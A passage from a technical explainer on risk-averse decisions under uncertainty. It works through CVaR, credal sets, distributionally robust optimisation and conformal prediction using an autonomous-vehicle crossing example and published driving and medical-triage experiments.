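Evaluating the finished policy separately would have exposed the gap. In the second example of Hau and colleagues, enough simulated runs would have shown a CVaR close to 0 instead of −100. This check needs a faithful simulator and enough runs to sample the tail adequately, but no optimality theorem. Simulation would not have revealed that a better policy existed, but for a safety case the actual risk matters more than whether it is the lowest possible. Developers can also test a planner on problems small enough to list every policy, such as the first counterexample, where only two policies matter.

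Tests can also be wrong. In a first audit, Prasad concluded that none of the risk the agents claimed was real, because copying the game had also copied its random number generator, so every run repeated the same random events. The code gave no error, and Prasad noticed the mistake only because a game with random events had become predictable. A proof and a simulation are unlikely to fail in the same way, so there is good reason to ask for both.

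## Decisions when the probabilities are uncertain

Simulating a finished policy exposes a planner's mistakes only if the simulator uses the right probabilities. The calculations for the crossing have so far assumed a 3% chance of a person, a figure supplied by a model. Suppose instead that the vehicle has only its own records of 30 shapes like the one ahead, all of which turned out to be shadows. The estimated probability of a person would then be 0, but 30 cases are too few to rule one out.

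### Risk and ambiguity

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty where they do not, which researchers now usually call ambiguity. Some doubted that the distinction mattered in practice, because anyone who has to bet acts as if they had settled on a probability.

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) challenged this view with a thought experiment. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on. Most people prefer to draw from the urn with the known ratio, whichever colour they bet on. No probabilities can explain this preference for both colours. Preferring the known urn when betting on red would mean that red has a chance below 50% in the unknown urn, and preferring it when betting on black would mean the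 same for black, but the two chances must add up to 100%.

According to Ellsberg, people who prefer to bet on the known urn also consider how good their information is. Preparing for the worst outcome would not explain their preference, because that outcome is $0 for either urn. Several distributions seem reasonable for the unknown urn, and a sample of balls would rule some of them out. Someone who has drawn two red and two black balls from the unknown urn is less reluctant to bet on it, but still prefers the known one.

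The ambiguity-averse choices that Ellsberg observed violate the sure-thing principle, which is closely related to the independence axiom that CVaR violates. Leonard Savage, who had made the principle a requirement of rationality, made the same choices when Ellsberg tested him. This casts some doubt on the principle, but it doesn't show that a machine should dislike ambiguity too.

A better reason for caution is that estimates contain errors, and an agent that compares many actions tends to pick one whose loss it has underestimated. This would harm even an agent with no aversion to unknown probabilities. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that several fields have discovered the effect independently, under names such as "the optimizer's curse".

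### What 30 shadows can rule out

If the true probability of a person is p, the chance of seeing 30 shadows in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

Based on the records, the 95% upper bound on the probability that the shape ahead is a person is therefore 9.5%, provided that the 30 cases were independent and the shape is of the same kind. The table compares decisions based on the estimate with decisions based on the bound.

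| Rule | Probability used | Proceed | Slow | Stop | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0 | 0 | 5 | 20 | Proceed |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 20 | Proceed |
| Expected loss | 9.5% | 95 | 14.0 | 20 | Slow |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 9.5% | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | Stop |

With an estimate of 0, proceeding appears to have no bad outcomes, so the vehicle drives on whatever the value of α. With the upper bound, the worst 5% of outcomes all involve a person and the vehicle stops. (The 5% in the bound and the 5% in CVaR are separate choices that happen to be equal.)

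### Credal sets and robust decisions

The range from 0 to 9.5% is a simple credal set, meaning a set of probability distributions that are all plausible given the data. Formal definitions also require the set to be closed and convex, so it includes every mixture of its members. Distributionally robust optimisation chooses the action whose average loss is lowest under the worst distribution in such a set P:

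min over a { max over q in P of E_q[ℓ(s, a)] }

Kuhn and colleagues place distributionally robust optimisation between stochastic programming, which relies on a single probability distribution, and robust optimisation, which uses no probabilities and optimises for the worst outcome in a chosen range. They credit the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 worked out how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

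The method also gives the agent an upper bound on its average loss at a chosen confidence level. Simeone shows that an average loss estimated from data is too low about half the time, even in large samples. The worst-case average loss over the credal set, by contrast, is at least as high as the true average loss whenever the set contains the true distribution. If the set does so with probability at least 1 − δ, the true average loss exceeds the worst case with probability at most δ. For a vehicle that slows after 30 shadows, the average loss is therefore at most 14.0, with 95% confidence.

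A common way to build a credal set is to include every distribution within some distance of the observed frequencies p̂. The choice of distance is critical for events missing from the data. One popular choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q ln(q/p̂), which is infinite if q gives any probability to an outcome that never occurred. A set built this way from the 30 shadows contains no distribution in which people ever appear, whatever finite distance the engineer allows.

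*Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) and *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) both criticise such sets for this reason and use the Wasserstein distance instead. It measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. A Wasserstein set can include rare events that the data lack, although at the crossing an engineer would have to decide how "far" a shadow is from a person. Another remedy is to swap the two distributions in the Kullback–Leibler formula. The divergence then stays finite, and with a suitable limit it gives exactly the 9.5% bound.

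### Why CVaR misses a wrong estimate

CVaR is itself a worst-case average. According to a theorem that Kuhn and colleagues attribute to Artzner and colleagues and to Freddy Delbaen, so is every coherent risk measure, under a mild continuity condition. For each such measure ρ there is a set Q of distributions with

ρ(Z) = max over q in Q of E_q[Z]

For the expected loss, Q contains only the estimated distribution p. For CVaR, it contains every distribution that raises the probability of each state by a factor of at most 1/α:

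Q = { q : q(s) ≤ p(s)/α for every state s }

When p is 3% and α is 0.05, the limit for a person is the 60% found earlier, but when p is 0, the limit is 0/0.05 = 0. CVaR protects against bad luck under the estimated distribution by giving more weight to bad outcomes that the estimate allows, so it can't account for a danger that the estimate leaves out.

CVaR gives partial protection when the estimated probability is too low but not zero. Suppose the model's estimate is 0.1% and the true probability is 3%. The worst distribution in Q then has a probability of 2%, and the CVaR of slowing is 6.9, below even the true average of 7.85. The vehicle slows, but with the correct probability and the same α it would have stopped.

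Nishimura, Mercat and colleagues (2022) claim in *RAP* that a robot minimising CVaR becomes robust to inaccuracies in its model. They tested this with a simulated car and a pedestrian who crosses the road either slowly or quickly. When they made the pedestrian 25% slower after training, a loss based on time to collision rose from 0.23 to 0.44 for a planner that minimised the average. The loss was 0.37 for a planner using CVaR at α = 0.05, and 0.34 for the RAP method, which trains the predictor to exaggerate dangerous paths. The claim is therefore partly right, but neither method came close to the original 0.23. The model had also been trained on slow pedestrians, so it already gave some probability to the dangerous case.

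### A credal set that widens where data are few

A real vehicle will rarely have met the same shape 30 times, so someone has to decide which past cases are similar enough to count. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, measure similarity using the internal features of a trained network. They give each training example a weight between 0 and 1, which is higher the closer its features are to those of the new input. The sum of the weights, e, serves as the number of relevant observations, and the weighted shares of the labels give a local estimate p̂.

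A distribution q belongs to the credal set if it explains those observations at least β times as well as p̂ does, where β lies between 0 and 1. This is equivalent to

Σ p̂ ln(p̂/q) ≤ ln(1/β) / e

The set widens as e falls. With β = 0.05 and no people among the similar examples, the upper limit on the probability of a person is 9.5% when e is 30 and 63% when e is 3.

Earlier credal methods mostly base the width of the probability set on disagreement between models, which can be small on unfamiliar inputs. Löhr and colleagues trained networks on images of blood cells and tested them on breast scans. Their method assigned more epistemic uncertainty to the scan than to the blood-cell image in 98% of random pairs. For each of the six earlier methods they tested, the figure was below 10%, so those methods usually assigned less uncertainty to the unfamiliar scans than to the cells.

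To turn the set into a decision, Löhr and colleagues combine it with the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula for CVaR. The agent minimises

max over q in P of E_q[max(ℓ − v, 0)]

where v is the amount set aside in advance, normally tuned on held-out data. If β is 1, the set shrinks to the estimate and the rule becomes ordinary CVaR minimisation. If α is 1, it becomes distributionally robust optimisation of the average. The agent therefore has separate settings for bad luck and for ignorance.

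### The driving task

Löhr and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated car that plans a route across a grid from fixed records. The short route takes 8 steps and crosses three hazard cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, so about 27% of drives along it end in a crash. The safe detour takes 26 steps. The penalty for a crash is small enough in this task that the short route has the better average loss, −20.4 against −14 for the detour (negative losses are gains).

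The records contained 1,000 observations of each safe cell and between 1 and 50 of each hazard cell. A planner that minimised the average under its estimates crashed on 27% of drives overall. A planner that minimised CVaR under the same estimates also drove into the hazard when there were few observations of it, and switched to the detour only once the records contained enough crashes. The credal planner had no crashes at any number of observations.

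On a larger map, the short route crossed twelve hazard cells, and about 13.5% of drives along it ended in a crash. The crash rates below are for that map.

| Observations of each hazard cell | Average, estimated probabilities | CVaR, estimated probabilities | CVaR, credal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 67 | About 13% | About 13% | 0% |
| 90 | About 13% | About 10% | 0% |
| 167 to 400 | About 13% | 0% | 0% |

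(The 10% is an inference from the finding that this planner still crossed the hazard in 73% of the simulated datasets.)

Sixty-seven observations of every hazard cell were not enough because each cell has a crash probability of only 1.2%, so about 45% of the cells would still have no recorded crashes. A planner searching for the best route can choose a path through those cells, which is an example of the optimiser's curse.

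The result supports the argument about CVaR, but the task suits the credal planner. The detour is always the right choice at the tail probability used, α = 0.1, so a planner that refused to enter any poorly observed cell would also have chosen correctly every time. The task does not test whether the credal planner would take an unfamiliar but harmless shortcut.

It also depends on having enough data about the detour. Even after 1,000 observations per cell without a crash, the upper bound on each safe cell's crash probability is still slightly above zero, and over the detour's 25 cells these bounds add up to a worst-case crash probability of 4.6%. With only 100 observations per cell, the worst case would be about 38%, and the planner might have no route that looked safe.

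### Triage and shifted images

A simulated triage task gives better evidence about excessive caution because its safest action has a high loss when it is unnecessary. Patients are healthy, have flu or have sepsis, and the agent can send them home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. Sending home a patient with sepsis has a loss of 20, while admitting a healthy one has a loss of 8. Only about 6 of the 120 septic patients in the training data had an unusual presentation, and almost everyone else who presented that way was healthy.

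Compared with an ordinary classifier that minimised average loss, the credal method reduced CVaR from 10.2 to 6.7 but raised average loss from 1.63 to 1.97. Applying the CVaR rule to the classifier's own probabilities also reduced tail losses, but average loss was roughly three times as high because the rule sent nearly everyone to intensive care. The credal set made the agent more selective in this task. Its advantage over the ordinary classifier shrank when the training data included 30 of the unusual cases, and an ensemble-based credal method then did slightly better. This is what one would expect if the benefit comes from handling missing evidence.

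Löhr and colleagues also tested classifiers on medical images with artificial corruptions. On tissue images, the method's CVaR matched or beat that of the other methods at every level of corruption, and its advantage grew as the corruption got worse. Its average performance was slightly lower on clean images and somewhat higher on badly corrupted ones.

These results are less impressive because they use the logarithmic loss, which has no upper limit and severely penalizes confident mistakes, so any hedging helps. A classifier that gave every class the same probability would also have a good CVaR, although it would be useless to a doctor. The gaps between the methods were smaller under a loss with an upper limit.

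### An earlier test on a physical car

In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) trained a one-tenth-scale car to drive fast around a figure-eight course by trial and error. Several networks each predicted a distribution of future losses, and the car minimised the CVaR of the pooled distribution. If only one network predicts a rollover, the pooled distribution still has a tail of large losses.

At the crossing, suppose one model gives a probability of 0% and another gives 6%. The CVaR of proceeding is 0 under the first and 1,000 under the second, an average of 500. Pooling the models gives a probability of 3% and a CVaR of 600, which is more cautious than averaging the two CVaRs but less cautious than using a credal set, whose worst case would be 1,000. Pooling fails if no model detects the danger. Stachowicz and Levine therefore trained their networks to be uncertain about speeds the car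 had not yet tried, and raised its speed limit only as the predicted tail outcomes improved.

During training, the car failed twice with RACER, both times at low speed, and four times with a standard algorithm, twice at above 2 metres per second. RACER also reached a higher final speed, 3.32 metres per second instead of 2.92. Two failures against four is very weak evidence, but RACER also failed less often in simulation. On flat ground, it averaged 69 failures per training run, compared with 287 for the standard algorithm. Without its treatment of epistemic uncertainty, RACER averaged 122, so most of the improvement came from the CVaR objective and the gradual speed limit. Stachowicz and Levine do not claim that the method provides the kind of safety guarantee a full-size vehicle would need.

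### Timidity and the size of the set

An agent that always prepares for the worst plausible distribution may be too cautious to be useful. The table shows how many sightings without a person the vehicle would need before it changed its behaviour at the crossing, if it always used the 95% upper bound.

| Rule | Stops | Slows | Proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | Up to 17 sightings | 18 to 540 | From 541 |
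| CVaR, α = 0.05 | Up to 377 | 378 to about 10,800 | After that |

For common shapes, the set shrinks as data accumulate, until the agent is in effect using the true distribution. For a rare shape, the vehicle may never collect 10,800 sightings. Stopping for that shape causes little disruption overall because it is rare, but a city contains many kinds of rare shape, and a vehicle that treated each as new would stop constantly. The vehicle needs a good measure of similarity to pool them, and a bad measure could pool a person in an unusual costume with the shadows. Löhr and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the quality of the network's features.

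RACER provides some evidence that a cautious agent need not be slow, since the car drove faster than the less cautious alternative. But in simulation, RACER's performance dropped sharply when the objective covered only the worst 5% of outcomes or less.

A harder objection is that the size of the set is arbitrary. Löhr and colleagues used β = 0.95 in the triage task and β = 0.15 in the driving task. For the 30 shadows, these values give upper limits of about 0.17% and 6.1%. A vehicle minimising CVaR at α = 0.05 would slow under the first limit and stop under the second.

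Engineers can instead choose the size so that the set contains the true distribution with a stated probability. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) argues that properly calibrated Wasserstein sets have this property. A confidence level, which at least has a plain meaning, then replaces the arbitrary radius. The choice is still partly arbitrary, because different valid methods give different sets. A general-purpose bound that Simeone describes allows the probability of a person to be as high as 27% after 30 shadows, at the same 95% confidence. A vehicle minimising the worst-case average would stop with the 27% bound but only slow down with the 9.5% one. Löhr and colleagues' sets have no such guarantee so far. Prediction sets, which contain outcomes instead of distributions, do have guarantees, and Löhr and colleagues leave open whether a similar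 one is possible for their sets.

A Bayesian would replace the set of probabilities with a prior. If the vehicle's prior treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after 30 shadows without a person, its probability that the next one is a person is 1/32, or about 3.1%. It would slow down if it minimised the average and stop if it minimised CVaR, almost exactly as in the original example. However, a prior equivalent to a thousand earlier shadows without a person would lower the probability to about 0.1%, and a vehicle minimising the average would proceed. The choice of prior is therefore as open to dispute as the size of the set.

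The set has one practical advantage over a single figure. If the same action is best under every distribution in it, the engineer can stop arguing about the set's size. After 30 shadows, the data alone do not determine the best action, since a vehicle minimising the average should proceed if the probability is 0 and slow if it is 9.5%.

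## Prediction sets with a guaranteed error rate

A prediction set, unlike a credal set, contains possible answers, such as "shadow" and "person". Its coverage is the probability that the true answer is among them. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Craig Saunders introduced in 1999, can build such a set from any model's output. The stated coverage holds even if the model is badly wrong and the dataset is small, so the method appeals to people who must vouch for a learned component they cannot inspect.

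### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version needs a trained model and some labelled cases that played no part in its training. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe it in four steps:

1. Train the model on one part of the data and set aside the other part, the n calibration cases.
2. Choose a score that is high when an answer fits the model's prediction badly, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gives to that answer. Compute it for the true answer of every calibration case.
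3. Sort the scores and take the kth smallest as the threshold, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new case, include every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 999 calibration cases and α = 0.05, k is 0.95 × 1,000 = 950, so the threshold is the 950th smallest score.

Suppose the 999 cases are unclear shapes like the one at the crossing. The model gives each a 3% probability of being a person, and 30 of them are people. The true answer has a score of 0.03 for the 969 shadows and 0.97 for the 30 people. The 950th smallest score is 0.03, so the 95% set for the next shape contains only "shadow". For α = 0.01, the threshold is the 990th smallest score, 0.97, and the set contains both answers.

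When the answer is a number, such as a pedestrian's distance from the kerb in two seconds, the score can be the size of the prediction error. The set is then an interval that extends above and below the prediction by the threshold.

### Why the guarantee holds

Put the new case's score, which nobody knows yet, together with the 999 calibration scores. If all 1,000 cases arrived in random order, the new score is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. It is within the threshold if it ranks among the lowest 950, so

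probability that the set contains the true answer = k / (n + 1) = 950 / 1,000 = 95%

The same step appears in the proofs of *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023). Tied scores can only raise the coverage. At the crossing, for example, a set containing only "shadow" is right about 97% of the time.

The argument doesn't rely on any property of the model. A poor model gives high scores to many true answers, which raises the threshold and enlarges the sets, but the coverage stays the same. The only assumption is that the cases, old and new, are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent cases from the same source are exchangeable. The choice of score doesn't affect the guarantee, but Angelopoulos and colleagues call it the most important decision in practice, because a bad score produces sets too large to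 be useful.

The 95% coverage is an average over possible calibration datasets as well as over new cases, so a developer's one dataset may give lower coverage. If the cases are independent and the scores have no ties, coverage varies around 95% with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points for 999 calibration cases and about 2.2 points for 99.

Ranking also limits how low an error rate n calibration cases can usefully guarantee. The new case has a 1 in n + 1 chance of having the highest score, and the calibration data put no upper limit on that score. If α is below 1/(n + 1), then k is greater than n and the threshold is infinite. The set then contains every possible answer, and *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that its coverage is trivially correct. An informative set needs at least 19 calibration cases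 for an error rate of 5%, 999 for 0.1%, and 999,999 for one in a million. The vehicle that had seen 30 shadows could not get an informative set with an error rate below 1/31, or about 3.2%.

### From a set to an action

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* that an agent should base its decisions on a prediction set if it minimises value at risk (VaR), the loss level that its loss exceeds with probability at most α. The agent should consider only the answers in the set and choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss across them.

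Simeone gives a short proof for a single observation. Suppose the set contains the truth with a probability of at least 95%, and the chosen action's worst loss within the set is c. The loss can exceed c only when the truth lies outside the set, which happens at most 5% of the time, so the action's VaR is at most c. Conversely, if the action with the lowest VaR has a VaR of v, then the set of all answers for which it loses at most v contains the truth with a probability of at least 95%, by the definition of VaR. The action's worst loss within this set is at most v, so an agent given the set can achieve a VaR as low as one that knows the whole distribution.

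Kiyani and colleagues prove a similar result for coverage that holds only on average over observations, the kind that conformal prediction provides. They also show that no other rule gives a better guarantee under the worst-case distribution if the agent knows only the set and its coverage, and α is below 0.5.

The table applies the rule to the crossing.

| Prediction set | Worst loss, proceed | Worst loss, slow | Worst loss, stop | Best action |
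|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95%: shadow | 0 | 5 | 20 | Proceed |
| 99%: shadow or person | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | Stop |

A vehicle that minimises VaR makes the same choices at α = 0.05 and α = 0.01. Like VaR, the guarantee does not depend on how bad the remaining cases are. With the 95% set, the guarantee that the loss will be 0 in at least 95% of cases holds, but the vehicle drives into the person in the 3% of cases where there is one.

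### Counting the losses outside the set

Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, propose a different rule, for an agent that minimises its average loss. All the agent knows is that the truth lies in the set with a probability of at least 1 − α. In the worst case, the most harmful answer inside the set has probability 1 − α and the most harmful answer outside it has probability α. If w_in and w_out are an action's losses in those two cases, then

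worst-case average loss = w_in + α · max(w_out − w_in, 0)

With the 95% set at the crossing, this is 0 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 for proceeding, 5 + 0.05 × 95 = 9.75 for slowing, and 20 for stopping. The vehicle slows down, as it did when it minimised the average loss with a known probability of 3%. The rule is a form of distributionally robust optimisation, because a prediction set and its coverage define a credal set, which here contains every distribution that gives "shadow" a probability of at least 95%.

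More coverage does not always improve the decision. The 99% set contains both answers, so the rule becomes a plain worst-case rule and the vehicle stops. The larger set no longer indicates that a person is unlikely.

Wang and Dobriban derive their rule for sets whose coverage holds for every observation. Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average, so 9.75 is not a guaranteed limit for any particular kind of shape. Wang and Dobriban rely on experiments to show that the rule still works well with conformal sets.

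### Tests on chest X-rays

Both groups tested their methods on the COVID-19 Radiography Database, a collection of chest X-rays labelled normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 or lung opacity. They used 70% of the images to train a standard classifier, 10% for calibration and 20% for testing. The agent had four possible actions. The losses below come from Kiyani and colleagues, who drew up their table with the help of an AI model.

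| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Pneumonia | 10 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| COVID-19 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Lung opacity | 9 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

An agent that minimised its average loss using probabilities recalibrated by Kiyani and colleagues achieved the best average result, but it chose no action for more than 60% of the patients with COVID-19. With Kiyani and colleagues' method at α = 0.02, that share fell below 10%, and average utility was less than 5% lower. In a second test, on film recommendations, their method at α = 0.05 recommended 75% fewer films that the user had rated 1 or 2 out of 5, while average utility fell by 15%.

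The X-ray result depends heavily on the loss table, in which sending a COVID-19 patient away is only slightly worse than quarantining a healthy person (a loss of 10 against 8). A doctor shocked by the 60% could reasonably blame the table rather than the agent's rule of minimising the average loss.

Wang and Dobriban ran the test with the original loss table and again with the losses for severe mistakes multiplied by ten, so that taking no action for a COVID-19 patient had a loss of 100. With the original table, their rule performed much like that of Kiyani and colleagues, with slightly higher average losses and fewer critical mistakes (choosing the worst possible action for a sick patient). With the larger losses, Kiyani and colleagues' rule became much worse as α grew. Wang and Dobriban's rule made almost no critical mistakes, and its average loss was nearly as low as that of the agent that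 directly minimised average loss.

Some of this follows from the table alone. If the set contains only "normal", taking no action has a worst-case average loss of 100α, compared with 6 for more testing, so the rule selects testing when α exceeds 0.06. Above that level it also selects testing for every other possible set, so every patient is sent for more tests whatever the X-ray shows. The experiment confirms that the rule accounts for possibilities outside the set, but at these levels the sets don't affect the decision.

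Wang and Dobriban also built a toy driving task from photographs in BDD100K, a public driving dataset. A pretrained detector estimated whether something was close ahead and whether vehicles were close on the left or right. The agent could keep going, steer left, steer right or stop. A collision had a loss of 60, and stopping on a clear road had a loss of 6. Over 20 random splits of the data, their rule matched or beat the alternatives on average loss at every α, while the average loss of Kiyani and colleagues' method began to rise once α exceeded about 0.03. Each decision concerned a single photograph, so the task did not test how well a vehicle would handle moving objects or the consequences of its last action.

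### What an average can hide

Suppose that 2% of a vehicle's decisions are emergency manoeuvres, and its prediction sets miss the truth in all of them. The vehicle still meets a 5% limit on its overall error rate if its sets miss the truth in no more than about 3% of its other decisions, so a regulator who saw only that rate would have no reason to object.

An agent can even gain by concentrating its errors. In Kiyani and colleagues' formulation, the agent minimises its average certified loss, and it may give some observations less coverage than others as long as average coverage is high enough. Suppose every unclear shape has the same 3% probability of being a person and the error limit is 1%. The agent's optimal policy is to leave "person" out of the set for a third of the shapes and drive past them, which gives an error rate of exactly 1%. It stops for the rest, so its certified loss averages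 13.3, compared with 20 if it always stopped. The average is the same whichever third it drives past, so the choice could depend on an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the nearest parked car.

Kiyani and colleagues cite proofs that a finite dataset cannot guarantee 95% coverage for every observation separately without further assumptions. Engineers can instead define groups in advance, such as driving at night, and calibrate each group separately. Each group then needs its own calibration cases. If 2% of 999 cases are emergencies, that group has only about 20 cases, which is just enough for an error rate of 5%, and the threshold is the highest of the 20 scores.

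Grouping by the true answer, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call label-conditional coverage, would help most at the crossing. The prediction sets would then have to include "person" for at least 95% of actual people. All 30 people in the calibration data had a score of 0.97, so the threshold for "person" would be 0.97 and the set for every unclear shape would include "person". Under the worst-case rule, the vehicle would stop every time, which would protect pedestrians but treat a 3% risk as if it were a certainty.

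### A guarantee for each action

Engineers cannot determine in advance which cases will lead to an emergency manoeuvre, because the vehicle's action depends on the prediction set. Changing the threshold changes the sets, and therefore the actions and which cases count as emergencies. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that aims to ensure, for each action, that the set contains the truth in at least 95% of the cases where the agent takes that action. The agent's loss then stays within its certified limit at least 95% of the time for each action, rather than only overall.

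The method replaces the single threshold with one for each action. For each possible answer to a new case, it temporarily adds the case to the calibration data with that answer as its label and refits all the thresholds together. The fit penalizes a threshold that is too low 19 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so about 5% of the scores for each action lie above its threshold. The prediction set includes the answer if its score for the chosen action does not exceed that action's threshold.

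Zhu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on coverage, which shows how much unnecessary caution the method might add. Under mild conditions, the coverage for an action is at most

1 − α + (number of actions) / ((n + 1) × probability of that action)

With four actions, 999 calibration cases and an action that the agent takes 2% of the time, this upper bound is 95% + 20% = 115%, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 100%. With 9,999 cases, the bound is 97%. The method may therefore be far more cautious about rare actions than the 5% limit requires, unless the calibration set is large.

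They repeated the X-ray test with the original losses, α = 0.05 and 40 random seeds. The table compares their method with the earlier one. Critical errors are choices that lead to a highly adverse outcome for the patient.

| Method | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More testing | Critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiyani and colleagues | 30.9% | 0.7% | 0% | 68.4% | 3.99% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 4.9% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 91.3% | 0.35% |

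The new method reduced critical errors by more than 90% and was the only one tested that ever chose quarantine, but it also sent 91% of patients for more tests instead of 68%. Testing everybody would also have avoided sending any sick patient away, so a fair evaluation of the method would include that policy as a baseline.

Zhu and colleagues argue that the extra caution is small, because the average set grew by only 3.7%, from 3.25 labels to 3.37 out of a possible four. Set size is a poor measure of caution here. With this loss table, the worst-case rule chooses more testing for every set of two or more labels, so growing from one label to two changes the action and growing from three to four does not. (The figure of 3.25 also doesn't fit the action counts. The earlier method chose no action for 31% of patients, which requires a set containing at most one label, so its average set could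 not have exceeded 3.05 labels. The two figures may come from different runs.)

In a separate stress test, coverage for one rare action was between 92.7% and 93.4%, better than the earlier method's 87.1% but below the promised 95%. The shortfall may be due to chance or to imperfect fitting of the thresholds. The proof may also have a gap. It bounds the error rate for the action computed using the new case's true label, but the agent doesn't know that label and chooses its action from the finished set. The proof does not show that these two actions are always the same.

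Even a perfect action-conditional guarantee would not make the vehicle safe at the crossing, because it groups cases by what the agent did rather than what it should have done. When a vehicle fails to brake for a person, its action is "proceed", so the error is averaged with all the times it correctly drove past a shadow. Proceeding on the 95% set is right 97% of the time, so it satisfies this guarantee as well. The method does not catch a vehicle that never attempts an emergency manoeuvre, though it does catch one that fails in every emergency manoeuvre it attempts.

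### When the cases are not exchangeable

Every guarantee so far depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases. Suppose the vehicle moves to a street outside a school, where 8% of unclear shapes are people, but its model still gives each shape a 3% probability of being a person. The 95% set still contains only "shadow", so its coverage falls to 92%, and the vehicle's output doesn't show the change.

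If engineers know how the new conditions differ, they can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble those conditions. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) develops a weighted version of the threshold for data that are not exchangeable. But if the calibration data lack a kind of case, such as children in costume, no choice of weights will show how the model scores it.

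An agent can also cause the shift itself. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that plans around a pedestrian. The car keeps a margin around the pedestrian's predicted path, and it uses conformal prediction to calculate that margin from earlier encounters. But pedestrians react to cars, so when a new margin changes the car's route, it also changes how the pedestrian walks. The earlier encounters are then a poor guide to the next one.

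They simulated this with a pedestrian who moved away from the car, more strongly the closer it came, and a predictor that ignored this reaction. The target was for the pedestrian to stay within the margin for the whole encounter in 90% of runs. When the margin came from a single early calibration, coverage fell to almost zero. When the margin was recalibrated after every round of 1,000 runs, coverage still fell to almost zero in the early rounds, because each new margin described the pedestrian's response to the previous plan. Coverage recovered only once the margin had settled. The pedestrian left the predicted path by moving away from the car, so these failures do not mean that the car hit the pedestrian in nearly every run. A pedestrian who hurried across in front of the car could be in much more danger.

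Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' solution adds an allowance for the reaction:

new margin ≥ margin calibrated on the last round + β × (largest change in the car's controls)

where β limits how far the pedestrian's path can shift for each unit of change in the controls. The car starts with a margin large enough to be safe and reduces it gradually. In the simulation, this kept coverage at the 90% target while the margin shrank.

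In a second test, a drone flying among five others started with a margin of 8 metres. After the first round of flights, 1.31 metres appeared to be enough. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assumed that each metre of change in the margin could shift the other drones' paths by up to 0.6 metres, so they reduced the margin only to (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6 = 3.82 metres. After five rounds it was about 1 metre. The simpler methods also had no collisions in this test, because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions and changed their behaviour little.

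The guarantee requires a known limit, β, on how strongly others react. A researcher can calculate β for a simulated pedestrian, but nobody has a reliable value for real ones, and an estimate from past behaviour may not hold in unfamiliar cases. The proof that the margin settles also requires a figure below 1/3. That figure was 0.6 in the drone test, so the proof does not cover the test, although the margin did settle there.

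*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) also alternates between calibration and planning, and gives conditions under which the process converges. In simulations with two or three interacting agents, its success rates were up to 9.6% higher than those of other conformal methods.

Adaptive methods instead keep adjusting the threshold while the agent is working. They don't require knowing in advance how conditions will change, but their guarantee is weaker. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the guarantees of one recent method, AdaptNC, cover only the long-run average error rate. If it snows 5% of the time, a vehicle's prediction sets could meet a 5% limit on that average and still miss the truth throughout every snowstorm. Adjusting the threshold also requires finding out whether each set contained the truth, and a vehicle that drives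 past an unclear shape may never learn what it was.

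## When to hold back, ask for help or hand over control

When a prediction set contains both "shadow" and "person", a cautious vehicle slows down or stops. It could also ask somebody for help or let a simpler controller take over. An agent that does either of these abstains, meaning that it declines to act on its own judgement. Abstaining also has a loss, which depends on how long the help takes and how often the helper is wrong.

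### The loss from asking

Suppose the vehicle at the crossing can send its camera images to a remote operator, at a loss of 6 for the delay and the operator's time. It then proceeds if the operator reports a shadow and stops if the operator reports a person. With an operator who is always right, the expected loss is

6 + 0.97 × 0 + 0.03 × 20 = 6.6

This is better than slowing, which has an expected loss of 7.85. But if the operator misses a share m of the people, the vehicle drives into them at a loss of 1,000 when it should have stopped at a loss of 20. The expected loss becomes

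6.6 + 0.03 × 980 × m = 6.6 + 29.4m

An operator who misses 10% of people brings it to 9.54, which is worse than slowing. Asking and slowing break even at a miss rate of about 4%. Mistaking a shadow for a person matters less, because a needless stop adds a loss of only 20. An operator who never missed a person could mistake about 6% of shadows for people before asking stopped being worthwhile.

| Action | Expected loss | CVaR, α = 0.05 |
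|---|---|---|
| Slow | 7.85 | 62 |
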